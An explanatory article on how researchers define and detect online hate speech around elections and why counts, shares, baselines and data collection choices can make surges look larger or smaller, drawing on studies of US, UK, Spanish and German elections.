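# Online Hate Speech Around Elections: How Surges Are Measured and Why Detectors Miss Context

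## What counts as hate speech in election talk, and how software looks for it

Online hate speech is language on social media, forums and comment pages that attacks or degrades people because of a group identity such as ethnicity, religion, gender or sexuality. Researchers and monitoring organisations often report more of it around elections, and *Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kentmen-Cin, 2025), a review of 79 political science articles, lists elections among the drivers of hate speech. Do elections make online speech more hateful, or do people post more of everything when a vote is near? In the second case, the number of hateful posts (the hate count) rises while their share of all posts (the hate share) stays flat. Nobody can read millions of posts by hand, so can software tell the difference?

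There is no agreed definition of hate speech, so what counts, and how software looks for it, depends on the study. Siegel's *Online Hate Speech* describes a range from any speech directed at an identifiable group for arbitrary reasons to "dangerous speech", language with a direct link to mass violence. Platforms' rules also differ, so a post that one removes may stay up on another.

### Hate speech, abuse, toxicity and threats

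Three other terms overlap with hate speech. Abuse is insulting or hostile language aimed at a person, whether or not it concerns a group identity. Toxicity is a score that general-purpose software gives a text for how rude or hostile it sounds. A violent threat is a statement threatening physical harm, though some studies also count wishes for harm.

Some invented posts about a fictional mayoral candidate, Dana Brook, show how hate speech, abuse, toxicity and violent threats differ. "People of her faith should not be running our town" is hate speech in polite words, so software that scores rudeness may miss it. "Brook is a lazy liar" is abuse, because it insults a person, not a group. "This damn ballot paper is a stupid mess" attacks nobody, but its vocabulary could give it a high toxicity score. "If Brook's canvassers knock here again, they'll leave with a broken nose" is a violent threat,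 though it contains no swear word and targets no group. A single post can fit several of these categories.

Platforms define prohibited speech differently. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers serious threats and hate speech in separate policies. X, formerly Twitter, bans threats and any expression of a desire for violence under the same rule, so a count of posts that break it would include both.

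### Three working definitions

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This definition has no legal force and is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international human rights law prohibits. It excludes communication about states, their offices and symbols, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith.

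Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rule, as it stood in late November 2026, bans "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or serious disease. It does not protect political party. Attacks include dehumanising comparisons, slurs, serious insults and calls for exclusion, which Meta defines to include denying a group the right to take part in politics. The Intercept (2025) reported that Meta loosened the rule in January 2025. The February 2024 version gave "I hate" and "I don't respect" as examples of banned contempt when aimed at a protected group, but neither phrase is on the current list. Counts of violations of Meta's rule at the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 midterms therefore use different definitions.

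Academic researchers write their own rules for the people who label posts. In *Trumping Hate on Twitter?*, a study of the 2016 US election, Siegel, Nikitin and colleagues told their labelers to look for bias-motivated, hostile and malicious language aimed at people because of their "actual or perceived innate characteristics".

The feature common to all three is the reason for the attack. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research, platforms, official bodies and two chatbots into 14 elements. It classes content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual as offensive language, and as hate speech only if the attack is also "motivated by inherent characteristics that are attributed to that group".

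### Cases that elections produce

That extra element is hard to apply to campaign talk. The table gives one interpretation of how each definition applies to posts that are common during elections.

| Post | United Nations | Meta, November 2026 | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur aimed at a politician outside the slurred group | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Insult to a party's voters, as voters | Party not listed, but the list is open | No | No, unless it uses a slur |
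| Attack on a candidate for belonging to a religion | Yes for a challenger, unclear for an officeholder | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on the religion's beliefs | No | Only where it may contribute to imminent harm | No |
| Harsh criticism of a policy | No | No | No |

Siegel and colleagues count a tweet that uses a racial or homophobic slur against Donald Trump as hate speech, regardless of his own identity. The reasoning behind such a rule is that a slur degrades the group it names even when it is aimed at someone else. Meta's February 2024 rule included a sentence to that effect. The current version omits it but still requires that content target people on the basis of their own protected characteristics, so a moderator could decide either way. The United Nations definition includes perceived identity, but it covers such a slur only if the author believes, or pretends to believe, that the politician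 belongs to the group. The choice matters in a presidential race because a great many insults are aimed at two people.

Platform definitions of hate speech mostly exclude attacks on a party's voters. Before Twitter widened its hateful conduct rule in July 2019, it asked users about protecting "identifiable groups". According to Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019), respondents found that phrase too broad and wanted to stay free to use language covered by the rule when talking about political groups. Partisan contempt can therefore rise sharply during a campaign without increasing the count of hate speech. However, Meta sometimes treats a word or phrase as a proxy for a protected characteristic, depending on local usage. Where a party draws its support largely from one ethnic or religious community, an insult to its voters may be such a proxy and so count as hate speech.

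The definitions protect religious believers but leave their beliefs open to attack. "Nobody of Brook's faith should hold office" targets people, and under Meta's rule it also looks like a call for political exclusion. "Brook's faith teaches nonsense" targets an idea, but Meta still removes such attacks if they are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination. It names an election as an example of the "heightened tension" that its reviewers take into account, so it could allow a sentence about a religion in a quiet year and remove the same sentence shortly before an election. The United Nations text does not count communication about public officials as hate speech and states no exception for remarks about an official's religion, so a mayor running for re-election is less clearly covered than her challenger.

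The definitions agree that criticism of policy is not hate speech. "The border plan is cruel and idiotic" criticizes a measure, and in *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), X likewise promises not to act against criticism of institutions, practices and ideas. The definitions differ on phrases like "send them all home". Siegel cites research that treats such us-versus-them phrases as typical of hate speech. Meta protects migrants, as migrants, only from its most severe tier of attacks, and it puts calls for exclusion in the tier below. Facebook therefore seems to allow a phrase that some studies count as hate speech.

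### Four ways to find hateful posts

Software that looks for hate speech is a detector, and studies of elections have relied on four kinds.

To use a **word list**, a researcher compiles slurs and insults, and a program flags every post that contains one. Some versions adjust for the length of the text or catch misspellings by counting how many letters must change to turn one word into another. The method takes few resources and anyone can check it, but a match doesn't show how the author used the word. In the study by Siegel and colleagues, the list brought in as many harmless tweets as hateful ones. A list also misses any term it doesn't include, such as the code words "skypes" for Jews and "googles" for Black people, which some users on the American far right adopted.

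**Classifiers trained on labelled posts.** Here people first label a sample of posts as hateful or not, often disagreeing as they do so. A program turns each post into features, at its simplest the count of each word, and works out which features go with which label. The researchers then test it on labelled posts that they held back from training. Siegel and colleagues drew about 25,000 tweets from those their word list had matched, had three people label each one, trained on 70% and tested on the remaining 30%. Their classifier was of a type called Naive Bayes. From the labelled tweets it estimates how often each word occurs in hateful tweets and how often in harmless ones. For a new tweet with words w₁ to wₙ it calculates

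P(hate) × P(w₁ | hate) × … × P(wₙ | hate)

and the matching product for harmless tweets, then assigns whichever label has the larger result. "Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another, which is false but often does little damage.

The same researchers worried that their word list had missed new or coded vocabulary, so they also tried a method without a list. They used comments from Reddit forums notorious for racism as examples of hateful language and measured how closely tweets resembled them. This avoids disputes between annotators but assumes that comments are hateful because of the forum they appear in.

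The best-known ready-made toxicity scores come from Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched in February 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Perspective gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which Nieman Lab described at the launch as reflecting how similar the text is to comments that people had called toxic. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Separate scores cover insults, threats, profanity and "identity attack", which is the closest to hate speech. Researchers pick a threshold, often 0.7, and flag every text that scores above it.

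Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective is used almost two billion times a day, by more than 1,000 partners and in 18 languages. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it, 50 of which applied it to measure online discourse. Some used the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and acknowledged that the two differ. Others set out to study hate speech or political incivility but used the general toxicity score without mentioning the difference.

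A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, and it does not measure severity. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real comment section. The model scored only the first 501 characters of a text and took no account of who wrote it or to whom. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard test collection with a later version, about 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Anyone who scored one election in its own year and the next one four years later may have been comparing scores from different versions of the model.

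As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day of service. Researchers who used Perspective to study the US midterms can rerun their analysis only until then. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February, and attributes the shutdown to progress in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 existing datasets for later comparison.

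**Large language models with written instructions.** A large language model (LLM) is trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The researcher writes a prompt containing a definition and a question, a program sends it to the model with one post at a time, and the model returns a label. This requires no labelled training set, though researchers still need labelled posts to check the results. The definition is also explicit, and adding a sentence such as "count slurs even when the target is outside the slurred group" can settle a case that would otherwise depend on the model's defaults.

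A model given a definition of hate speech may not follow it faithfully. Melis and colleagues gave three small open models, now several generations old, definitions of varying detail and had them label 3,901 posts from each of three test collections. The wording changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. For some combinations of model and collection, a more detailed definition reduced the number of hateful posts missed, and for others it mainly reduced false alarms. One model refused to answer so often that the researchers had to force its replies into a fixed format.

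Companies now sell or give away models built to work this way, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take a policy as part of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues object that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that people keep no better records of prompts than Jigsaw kept of its models.

### Scoring the detector

To find out how good any of these detectors is, researchers compare its flags with human labels. Suppose a collection of 10,000 posts, 200 of them hateful, and a detector with these results:

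| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,560 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 160 / 400, or 40%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 160 / 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags: 240 / 9,800, or about 2.4%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

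F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector labels correctly, is 97% here but close to useless, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Siegel and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their hate speech classifier had 94% accuracy, 95% precision and 90% recall. Their classifier for white nationalist rhetoric had a higher accuracy of 97% but only 71% precision, because such rhetoric was much rarer among the labelled tweets. All the test tweets contained a word from the list, so the 90% recall doesn't account for hateful tweets that the list missed.

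For detectors that return a score, raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Sometimes no threshold works well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress in which the best F1 against human judgements of incivility, at any threshold, was 0.33.

Precision also depends on how much hate the collection contains. In the collections that Melis and colleagues used, 68% of the posts were hateful. If the detector from the table were run on such a collection with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would rise from 40% to about 99%, because there would be too few harmless posts to produce many false alarms. Detectors do worse in tests on everyday posts, where hate is rarer. *HateDay* (2024), a collection of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022 and labelled by hand, showed that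 standard academic datasets substantially overstate how well detectors work, and that performance on real posts was very low, especially in non-European languages.

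## How a surge is defined and counted

A surge is a rise in hate speech above a baseline, which is an earlier period or an unrelated topic used for comparison. Its size depends on what researchers count, which baseline they choose and which posts they collect. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether an election brought a surge even if a detector labelled every post correctly.

### Four measures

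Election studies mostly use four measures: the hate count, the hate share, the share of users posting hate, and abuse per target. The table shows them for an invented town where Dana Brook is running for mayor. H is the number of hateful posts, and N is the number of all posts in the collection. V is the number of users who wrote at least one hateful post, and U is the number who posted anything. A is the number of abusive replies Brook received, and R is the number of all replies to her.

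| Measure | Formula | Ordinary week | Election week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate count | H | 200 | 600 |
| Hate share | H / N | 200 / 10,000 = 2.0% | 600 / 50,000 = 1.2% |
| Share of users posting hate | V / U | 160 / 4,000 = 4.0% | 300 / 20,000 = 1.5% |
| Abuse per target, as a count | A | 50 | 320 |
| Abuse per target, as a rate | A / R | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 320 / 4,000 = 8% |

The hate count triples while the hate share falls by 40%, because thousands of people who rarely discuss the town's politics join in and most of them post nothing hateful. The share of users posting hate also falls, but those who do now average two hateful posts each, up from 1.25. In Brook's replies, both the hate count and the hate share rise. A local paper could accurately report that hate had tripled or that it had fallen by 40%.

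The number and proportion of abusive messages can also move in opposite directions in real elections. *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (2018) compares Twitter replies to members of Parliament around two general elections. Both measures rose for most groups of MPs. For male Labour MPs, the number of abusive replies rose but the proportion fell, while for male Scottish National Party MPs, the number fell but the proportion rose.

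The right measure depends on the question. A moderation team needs the count because it has to deal with every hateful post, while someone who wants to know whether the tone of the conversation has changed needs the share.

A count can also rise because a few people post more. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a monitoring group in Washington, found 1,111 posts targeting Muslim Americans by 46 Republican elected officials between February 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose by 1,450%, but five members of Congress wrote 73% of the posts. Finding out whether more officials had started posting this way would require counting how many did so each month.

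Which targets look worst affected by abuse depends on whether it is measured by count or rate. Liu (2026), in *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring*, gives the example of an account with 200 abusive replies out of 10,000 (2%), which ranks above one with 50 out of 500 (10%) by count but below it by rate. Liu then ranked candidates in a UK election both ways, using 3.5 million replies, about 158,000 of which were labeled abusive. Only eight candidates were in the top 25 on both lists.

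Rates for people who receive few replies are unstable, since two or three angry users can double them. Liu therefore used a smoothed rate:

(A + 50p) / (R + 50)

Here p is the average rate across all accounts. The formula in effect adds 50 replies with an average amount of abuse to each account, which hardly changes a famous candidate's rate but pulls an obscure candidate's rate towards the average. Even with this adjustment, high rates did not reliably last. Liu picked candidates using only the replies before a cutoff date, and tested three such dates. For one date, the high-rate group went on to receive clearly more abuse per reply than the high-count group. For the other two, the groups were about equal.

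The abuse rate for a group of targets can be calculated in two ways. *MP Twitter Abuse in the Age of COVID-19* (Gorrell et al., 2020) plots both for UK MPs, showing the abusive percentage of all replies pooled together and the average of each MP's own percentage. For the two accounts in Liu's example, pooling gives 250 / 10,500, or 2.4%, while averaging per person gives 6%. The pooled figure mostly reflects the experience of a few famous politicians.

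Counts can also make one group look like a preferred target when it is only discussed more. In the week around Germany's federal election of February 2025, the European Observatory of Online Hate's *Online Toxicity Around the 2025 German Federal Elections* found 166 extremely toxic posts about the far-right AfD and 56 about the Greens. But the AfD drew nearly three times as many posts overall, and the share that were extremely toxic was similar for both parties, at 0.51% for the AfD and 0.49% for the Greens.

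### The choice of baseline

On 4 August 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, who is Muslim, won the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Michigan. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Muslim Hate Targeting Abdul El-Sayed Surged 20-Fold After Primary Win* (2026) covers 38,280 Islamophobic posts that named him between 1 January and 10 August on X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Bluesky. In the seven days from the primary, there were 21,690 of them, or 3,099 a day. How steep a rise that is depends on the starting point:

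| Baseline | Posts a day in the baseline | The week of 4–10 August is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 3 August | 155 | 20 times higher |
| 1 January to 3 August | about 77 | 40 times higher |
| January to May | 44 | 70 times higher |

The Center gives the baselines of 155 and 44, and the middle one can be calculated from its totals. The baseline of 155 is better for measuring how much the primary win added to a campaign already under way. Comparing against 44 also captures the growth over June and July, so it is better for measuring how much the whole campaign changed. But the 44 doesn't come from a neutral period. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Middle East Eye's *'Sharp spike' in anti-Muslim posts on X since US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a jump in such posts that the Center had tracked. If some of those posts named El-Sayed, they raised the baseline.

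Low baselines also make large multiples easy to reach. The Center's separate count of all anti-Muslim posts on X in the US peaked at 11,883 on 5 August, the day after the primary. That was 115% above the average for the previous 30 days, or roughly double, while the narrower count of posts about El-Sayed grew twentyfold over the week. The broad count started from about 5,500 posts a day, so several thousand extra posts about El-Sayed could double it but not multiply it by 20.

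A surge looks larger when it is measured against a quiet month. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Islamophobia and the New York City Mayoral Election* (2025) reports that posts about Zohran Mamdani, the Muslim candidate who went on to win, rose by more than 450% from September to October 2025, from 2,744 to 15,123. October's average of about 490 posts a day was more than five times September's and twice July's. But it was less than half the average of over 1,000 a day in the last week of June, just after Mamdani won the Democratic primary.

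Longer comparisons raise the same problem. Gorrell et al. found that abuse made up about 2% of replies to UK MPs in 2015, over 5% in mid-2019 during the arguments over Brexit, around 4.5% near the December 2019 election and about 3.5% afterwards. The 2019 election looks like a surge compared with 2015, but abuse had fallen since that summer.

Researchers also need to use the same detector with the same settings for the baseline and the election period. The Samara Centre for Democracy, which tracks abuse of candidates in Canada, used to count a tweet as abusive when its model was at least 51% confident. For Toronto's 2023 election it raised the threshold to 70%, so a lower count than in earlier projects would not show that candidates were getting less abuse.

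### The missing total

What the El-Sayed figures lack above all is the total number of posts about him. Without it, nobody can work out the hate share. The relationship is simple:

change in hate share = change in hate count / change in total posts

The number of hateful posts rose to 20 times its earlier level. If the total number of posts also rose to 20 times its earlier level, the hateful share did not change. The share halved if the total rose to 40 times its earlier level, and quadrupled if the total rose to only five times. El-Sayed had just won the nomination in one of the year's most closely watched Senate races, so the total must have grown a great deal. The Center did not publish that total, its search terms, its method for deciding which posts were Islamophobic, or the number of accounts that posted them.

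For Mamdani, it did print the search, which required his name plus at least one term from a long list. The list includes "jihadist" and "sharia law", but also "radical", "enemy" and "traitor". A post about "Mamdani's radical rent plan" would match, and so would one that defended him against being called a terrorist. It counted all 35,522 matching posts as Islamophobic or xenophobic. Earlier, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Online Anti-Muslim Hate Surged After Zohran Mamdani’s NYC Mayoral Primary Win* examined 1,933 posts that its researchers had picked for their hate-related keywords or the posters' records, and found explicit anti-Muslim language in only 39.4%.

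Equality Labs' *Tracing Online Hate Against Zohran Mamdani* (2025) counted 17.1 million posts about him from January to October 2025 and classed 1.15 million of them, about 7%, as Islamophobic. The 1.15 million matches the sum of the counts for each term, so a post that contained both "terrorist" and "jihadi" was probably counted twice, which would make the true share lower. Equality Labs also classed 80% of 500 posts targeting Mamdani as Islamophobic, but its staff had selected those posts by hand. That figure is the Islamophobic share of attacks on him, so it is little help in estimating the share among all posts about him. A single total for ten months also can't show whether the share rose after the primary.

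FOX 2 Detroit's *Abdul El-Sayed’s win triggered wave of anti-Muslim rhetoric, analysis found* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of conservative commentators, which gives the closest figure to a share for El-Sayed. By 18 August, nearly one in three of their posts about him mentioned Islam, Muslims or sharia. This proportion covers only right-wing figures, and a mention of Islam isn't necessarily hateful.

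Hateful posts can multiply without making up a larger share of the conversation. The European Observatory of Online Hate's *The Most Divisive Elections Ever* analysed 666,390 English-language posts about the 2024 US election from Reddit, X, 4chan, Gab, YouTube and Facebook, covering 6 September to 12 November. Posts about the election rose by 1,020%, to about 11 times the previous month's number. Average toxicity, which the observatory scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (extremely hateful), stayed level, so the number of toxic posts rose sharply along with the total.

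An average can hide changes at the extremes, though. A hundred posts that all score 0.15 have the same average as 80 that score 0 and 20 that score 0.75. The flat average is good evidence against a general worsening of tone, but the share of extreme posts could still have changed. The European Observatory of Online Hate's *Quarterly Insights* covers 3.7 million messages in 24 languages on many subjects. Average toxicity in those messages was around 0.2 for most of late 2024 and fell to its lowest point, 0.13, at the beginning of November. A flood of ordinary election talk could have diluted the toxic posts and caused the dip, but so could a change in the mix of sources.

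Rifà, Massachs and colleagues (2024), in *Far-right party influence on polarization dynamics in electoral campaign*, used a detector to measure the share of hate speech in tweets for two Spanish elections. For the Andalusian regional election of 19 June 2022, it labelled an average of 14.9% of 8.1 million tweets as hate speech. For the Barcelona city council election of 26 May 2019, the average was 13.1% of 3.3 million tweets.

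In Andalusia, the number of hateful tweets rose as the vote approached, but harmless tweets rose faster, so the share of tweets that were hateful fell. After the election, the total number of tweets dropped to its lowest level and the hateful share rose. Counting hateful tweets would therefore place the surge before the vote, while measuring their share would place it after. The researchers think the share fell because opponents of the far-right party Vox joined the discussion in growing numbers and posted little hate. They also cite a suggestion that Spanish electoral law leads parties like Vox to moderate their language during campaigns.

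Barcelona's hate share was roughly constant in 2019, apart from a peak on 24 April. A debate for a different vote, the Spanish general election on 28 April, was televised that day. Many of the Barcelona tweets were in Catalan, which the detector had not been trained on, so the flat line is weaker evidence than the Andalusian curve.

### How researchers collect posts

A hate share applies only to the posts a study collected, and studies collect posts in very different ways. Most election studies search for keywords such as candidates' names, party slogans and hashtags. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) started from 46 million posts on X that matched keywords about the 2024 US election. It kept the five weeks around the vote and dropped reposts, replies and quotes, which left 726,566 original posts.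 OpenAI's moderation model flagged 15.2% of these as harmful in some way, but only 1.8% as hate. This is far below the 14.9% in Andalusia, but the two studies used different detectors and the Spanish one did not exclude replies or reposts, so we can't conclude from the gap that Spaniards post more hate than Americans.

Keyword collections can misrepresent surges because the people in them change from week to week as a vote nears. People who normally post about football or cooking start to mention candidates, and the share of hateful posts can fall even if no user posts less hate. A search that combines names with hostile words finds only posts that look hateful, so it can't show what share of all posts they make up.

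Researchers who collect **replies to candidates** can count the abuse each candidate receives and calculate its share of all replies to that person. This method misses posts that attack a candidate without addressing them, and most hate against groups that have no candidate in the race. Researchers can also follow a **list of accounts**, as in Democracy Reporting International's *Taking Europe’s pulse*, which covers key political accounts on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. Few of their posts were toxic, but those with inflammatory language drew more reactions than positive or neutral ones. If a platform shows popular posts to more people, hate will make up a larger share of what users see than of what politicians write.

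Only a random sample of all posts shows how hateful a platform is as a whole. *HateDay* used one, but it covers a single day, so there are no earlier or later days to compare. Hateful posts are also rare in such samples, which makes changes hard to detect. If 0.5% of posts are hateful and researchers label 10,000 a week, they will find about 50 hateful posts in a normal week, and chance alone will often move that number by seven in either direction. A real increase of a fifth, to 60, would be hard to tell from chance.

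Researchers have also lost much of the access that made totals and random samples possible. Rifà and colleagues collected their tweets through a free programme for academics, which Twitter ended in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Monitoring groups often use commercial "social listening" software instead. Equality Labs used Meltwater, and the Center used a similar tool for its Mamdani report, in which it also called on X to give researchers and civil society groups better access to data. This software can count the posts that match a search, but outsiders have little means of checking how much of each platform it covers.

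Deleted posts can also distort the count. The Center notes that its Mamdani data lack posts that disappeared before collection. If researchers collect a whole year's posts all at once just after an election, posts from the baseline months have had longer to disappear than recent ones. The count would then rise towards the vote even if people posted the same amount of hate every week.

### Two designs for testing a change

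A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of an election from a trend that was already under way. An **interrupted time series** deals with this by fitting a line to many measurements before a date and checking whether the later ones depart from it:

yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the hate share (or count) on day t, and T is the date of interest. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, the existing daily trend is b, and eₜ is the variation the line doesn't explain. The coefficients of interest are c, the sudden jump at T, and d, the change in slope after it. If the hate share jumps by 0.5 percentage points on election day and d is −0.05, the effect is gone after ten days. Siegel and colleagues found similar spikes in 2016, when hateful language rose after campaign events and soon fell back.

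The design works best for sudden events. An election builds up over months, and if hate speech was already rising in the final weeks, the fitted line will project that rise forward and hide part of the election's effect. Another event on the same date could also change the count. Counts on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so a standard significance test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

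Researchers can instead use software to search for the dates when a series changes. Rifà and colleagues did this and found a break on the day of the Andalusian election. But they had set the software's sensitivity by hand so that the changes around the vote would show up, which makes the break much weaker evidence than if it had appeared under settings chosen in advance.

**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group that the event did not affect, or affected less:

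effect = (Eₐ − E_b) − (Cₐ − C_b)

The estimated effect is (Ea − Eb) − (Ca − Cb), where E is the average hate share in the exposed places, C is the average in the comparison places, and a and b mark after and before. Suppose the hate share rises from 2.0% to 3.0% in states with a close race and from 1.8% to 2.3% in states without one. The estimated effect of the close race is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points. This assumes that, without the race, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier periods.

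It is hard to find a comparison state that an election did not reach online. Equality Labs identified more than 45 Republican officials from over 18 states who spread hostile narratives in the Mamdani cycle, along with 26 politicians and officials from other countries. Users in Texas were therefore exposed to New York's mayoral race. If hate also rises in the comparison states, subtracting that rise removes part of the election's effect, and the estimate comes out too small.

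Some researchers compare topics or types of post instead of places. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), which is not about an election, compares hateful tweets with a sample of ordinary ones from 2022. The number of ordinary tweets stayed stable for most of the year, while the number of hateful ones rose sharply after Musk bought Twitter in October, so a general increase in posting does not explain the rise. Among users who had posted hate in October or November, the proportion of hateful tweets quadrupled right after the purchase. Because this second result covers only those users, it doesn't show whether others started posting hate too.

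### From more hateful posts to a more hateful platform

News coverage often turns a rising count into a claim about the whole internet. IFLScience, for example, claimed in the headline of *You're Not Imagining It* that the internet "really does get more hateful around elections". The study it covered, *How U.S. Presidential elections strengthen global hate networks*, found that hate communities with about 50 million accounts became more closely linked around the 2020 vote and produced large amounts of new hateful content, but it did not measure hate as a share of everything people posted.

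The step from "hateful posts multiplied" to "the platform became more hateful" needs four premises:

1. The number of flagged posts rose above a fair baseline.
2. The flagged posts are hateful, and about as often in both periods.
3. Other posts did not multiply just as fast.
4. The collection represents the platform.

In El-Sayed's case, flagged posts clearly increased, since the count for the week after the primary far exceeds every baseline in the data. Without the search terms, it is harder to judge whether those posts were hateful. If a burst of news about a candidate also brings more posts that quote or condemn the insults, the detector will flag more harmless posts just when researchers are looking for a surge.

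The premise about other posts is the most likely to be wrong, because elections increase all kinds of political talk. It was wrong for the 2024 US posts, where toxicity stayed level while volume rose elevenfold, and in Andalusia, where harmless tweets grew more than hateful ones. There is no evidence either way for El-Sayed.

Counting posts that name one candidate is also a poor way to measure hate across a platform. People who already posted anti-Muslim content about other subjects may have switched to El-Sayed for a week, which would multiply the posts about him without adding any hate overall. The Center's broader count suggests that switching doesn't explain the whole increase. Six days after the result, anti-Muslim posts on X were still 59% above their level before the primary. But this count, too, comes without the total number of posts on X to compare it with.

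Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion could mean that more users posted hate or that the same users posted more of it. For Mamdani, the Center reported 17,752 accounts behind its 35,522 posts, an average of two posts each. There is no such figure for El-Sayed, so the 21,690 posts that week could have come from 20,000 people or from a few hundred very active ones.

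## Spikes around campaign events and voting days

Hateful posts jump around campaign events and voting days, but some of these spikes shrink or disappear once researchers divide by the total number of posts or leave out reposts. The jumps soon faded in the best-documented case, Twitter before and after the 2016 US election, which Siegel and colleagues followed for two years.

### Twitter and the 2016 US election

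The researchers collected tweets from 17 June 2015, the day after Donald Trump announced that he was running, to 15 June 2017, seven months after he won. More than 600 million tweets mentioned Trump or related keywords, and more than 150 million mentioned Hillary Clinton or related keywords. A third collection held about 400 million tweets by 500,000 randomly chosen American users. It included their tweets on any subject, so it is less affected by newcomers whose tweets begin to match the keywords as a vote nears.

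For each day, Siegel and colleagues calculated the hate count, the hate share, and the number and share of users posting hate. They identified hate speech with their word list and used the Naive Bayes classifier to remove false alarms. They then estimated the election's effect on the daily shares, using models with straight trends and models with trends that could curve. They found no persistent rise in hate speech or white nationalist language over the campaign or in the six months after the vote.

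They did find spikes, and the appendix by Siegel and colleagues matches the largest ones to events:

| Collection | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 14 April 2016 | Last debate of the Democratic primary |
| Clinton | 16 December 2016 | Clinton spoke publicly about Russian hacking |
| Clinton | 24 December 2016 | Trump praised Vladimir Putin for attacking Clinton |
| Clinton | 3 January 2017 | The Clintons said they would attend the inauguration |
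| Trump | 30 January to 1 February 2017 | Trump fired the acting attorney general, Sally Yates |
| Trump | 8 and 9 February 2017 | Judges ruled against Trump's travel ban |
| Trump | 29 to 31 January 2016 | Trump skipped a primary debate and held his own rally |
| Random sample | 9 February 2017 | The same travel ban ruling |
| Random sample | June 2017 | A terrorist attack in London and anti-sharia marches in the US |

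Three of the four largest spikes in tweets about Clinton came after she had lost the election, and the researchers do not list election day among the major dates in any collection. Misogyny drove most of the Clinton spikes, as well as the rise after Yates was fired, at least part of which targeted Yates and Clinton. The researchers see only one of the large spikes, on 13 July 2015 after Trump's remarks about Mexican immigrants, as a possible reaction to his rhetoric. They attribute the rest to general political contention and to outside events such as terrorist attacks.

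The detector flagged only a small share of tweets as hate speech, even on the worst days. On the charts for tweets about Clinton, the scale for misogynistic language goes up to about 1.5% of a day's tweets, and the scales for other kinds of hate go up to 0.4% or less.

Most of the spikes vanish when the researchers exclude retweets, so much of the increase on those days came from people passing on hateful tweets that others had written. Whether to include retweets depends on the question. A retweet spreads a slur to new readers and usually signals approval, and Siegel and colleagues kept retweets in their main results to capture how popular such tweets were. Excluding them is more useful for testing whether an event such as a debate moved more people to write something hateful, and most of these events did not. Cao and colleagues dropped reposts from their collection on the 2024 US election,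 so their data would probably miss most spikes of this kind.

### A second method, without a word list

Siegel and colleagues were surprised to find no lasting rise in hate speech. Their word list could have missed an event's effect completely if the event led users both to post more hate and to adopt new code words for it, so they repeated the analysis with the method that compares tweets with Reddit comments.

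The researchers grouped 65 forums, including sport, feminist, liberal, conservative and openly white nationalist ones, into 17 categories. They removed comments with more downvotes than upvotes, because members of a white nationalist forum tend to vote down visitors who argue with them. They also removed quotations, since people often quote a rival forum to mock it.

They then trained a program called fastText to guess which category a comment came from. It represents each word as a list of numbers learned in training, averages the lists for all the words in a text, and converts the result into a probability for each category. The researchers used it to calculate, for each day, the average probability that a tweet belonged with three white nationalist forums. The probability itself means little, because people write differently on Reddit and Twitter, but a rise over time would mean that tweets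 had begun to sound more like those forums.

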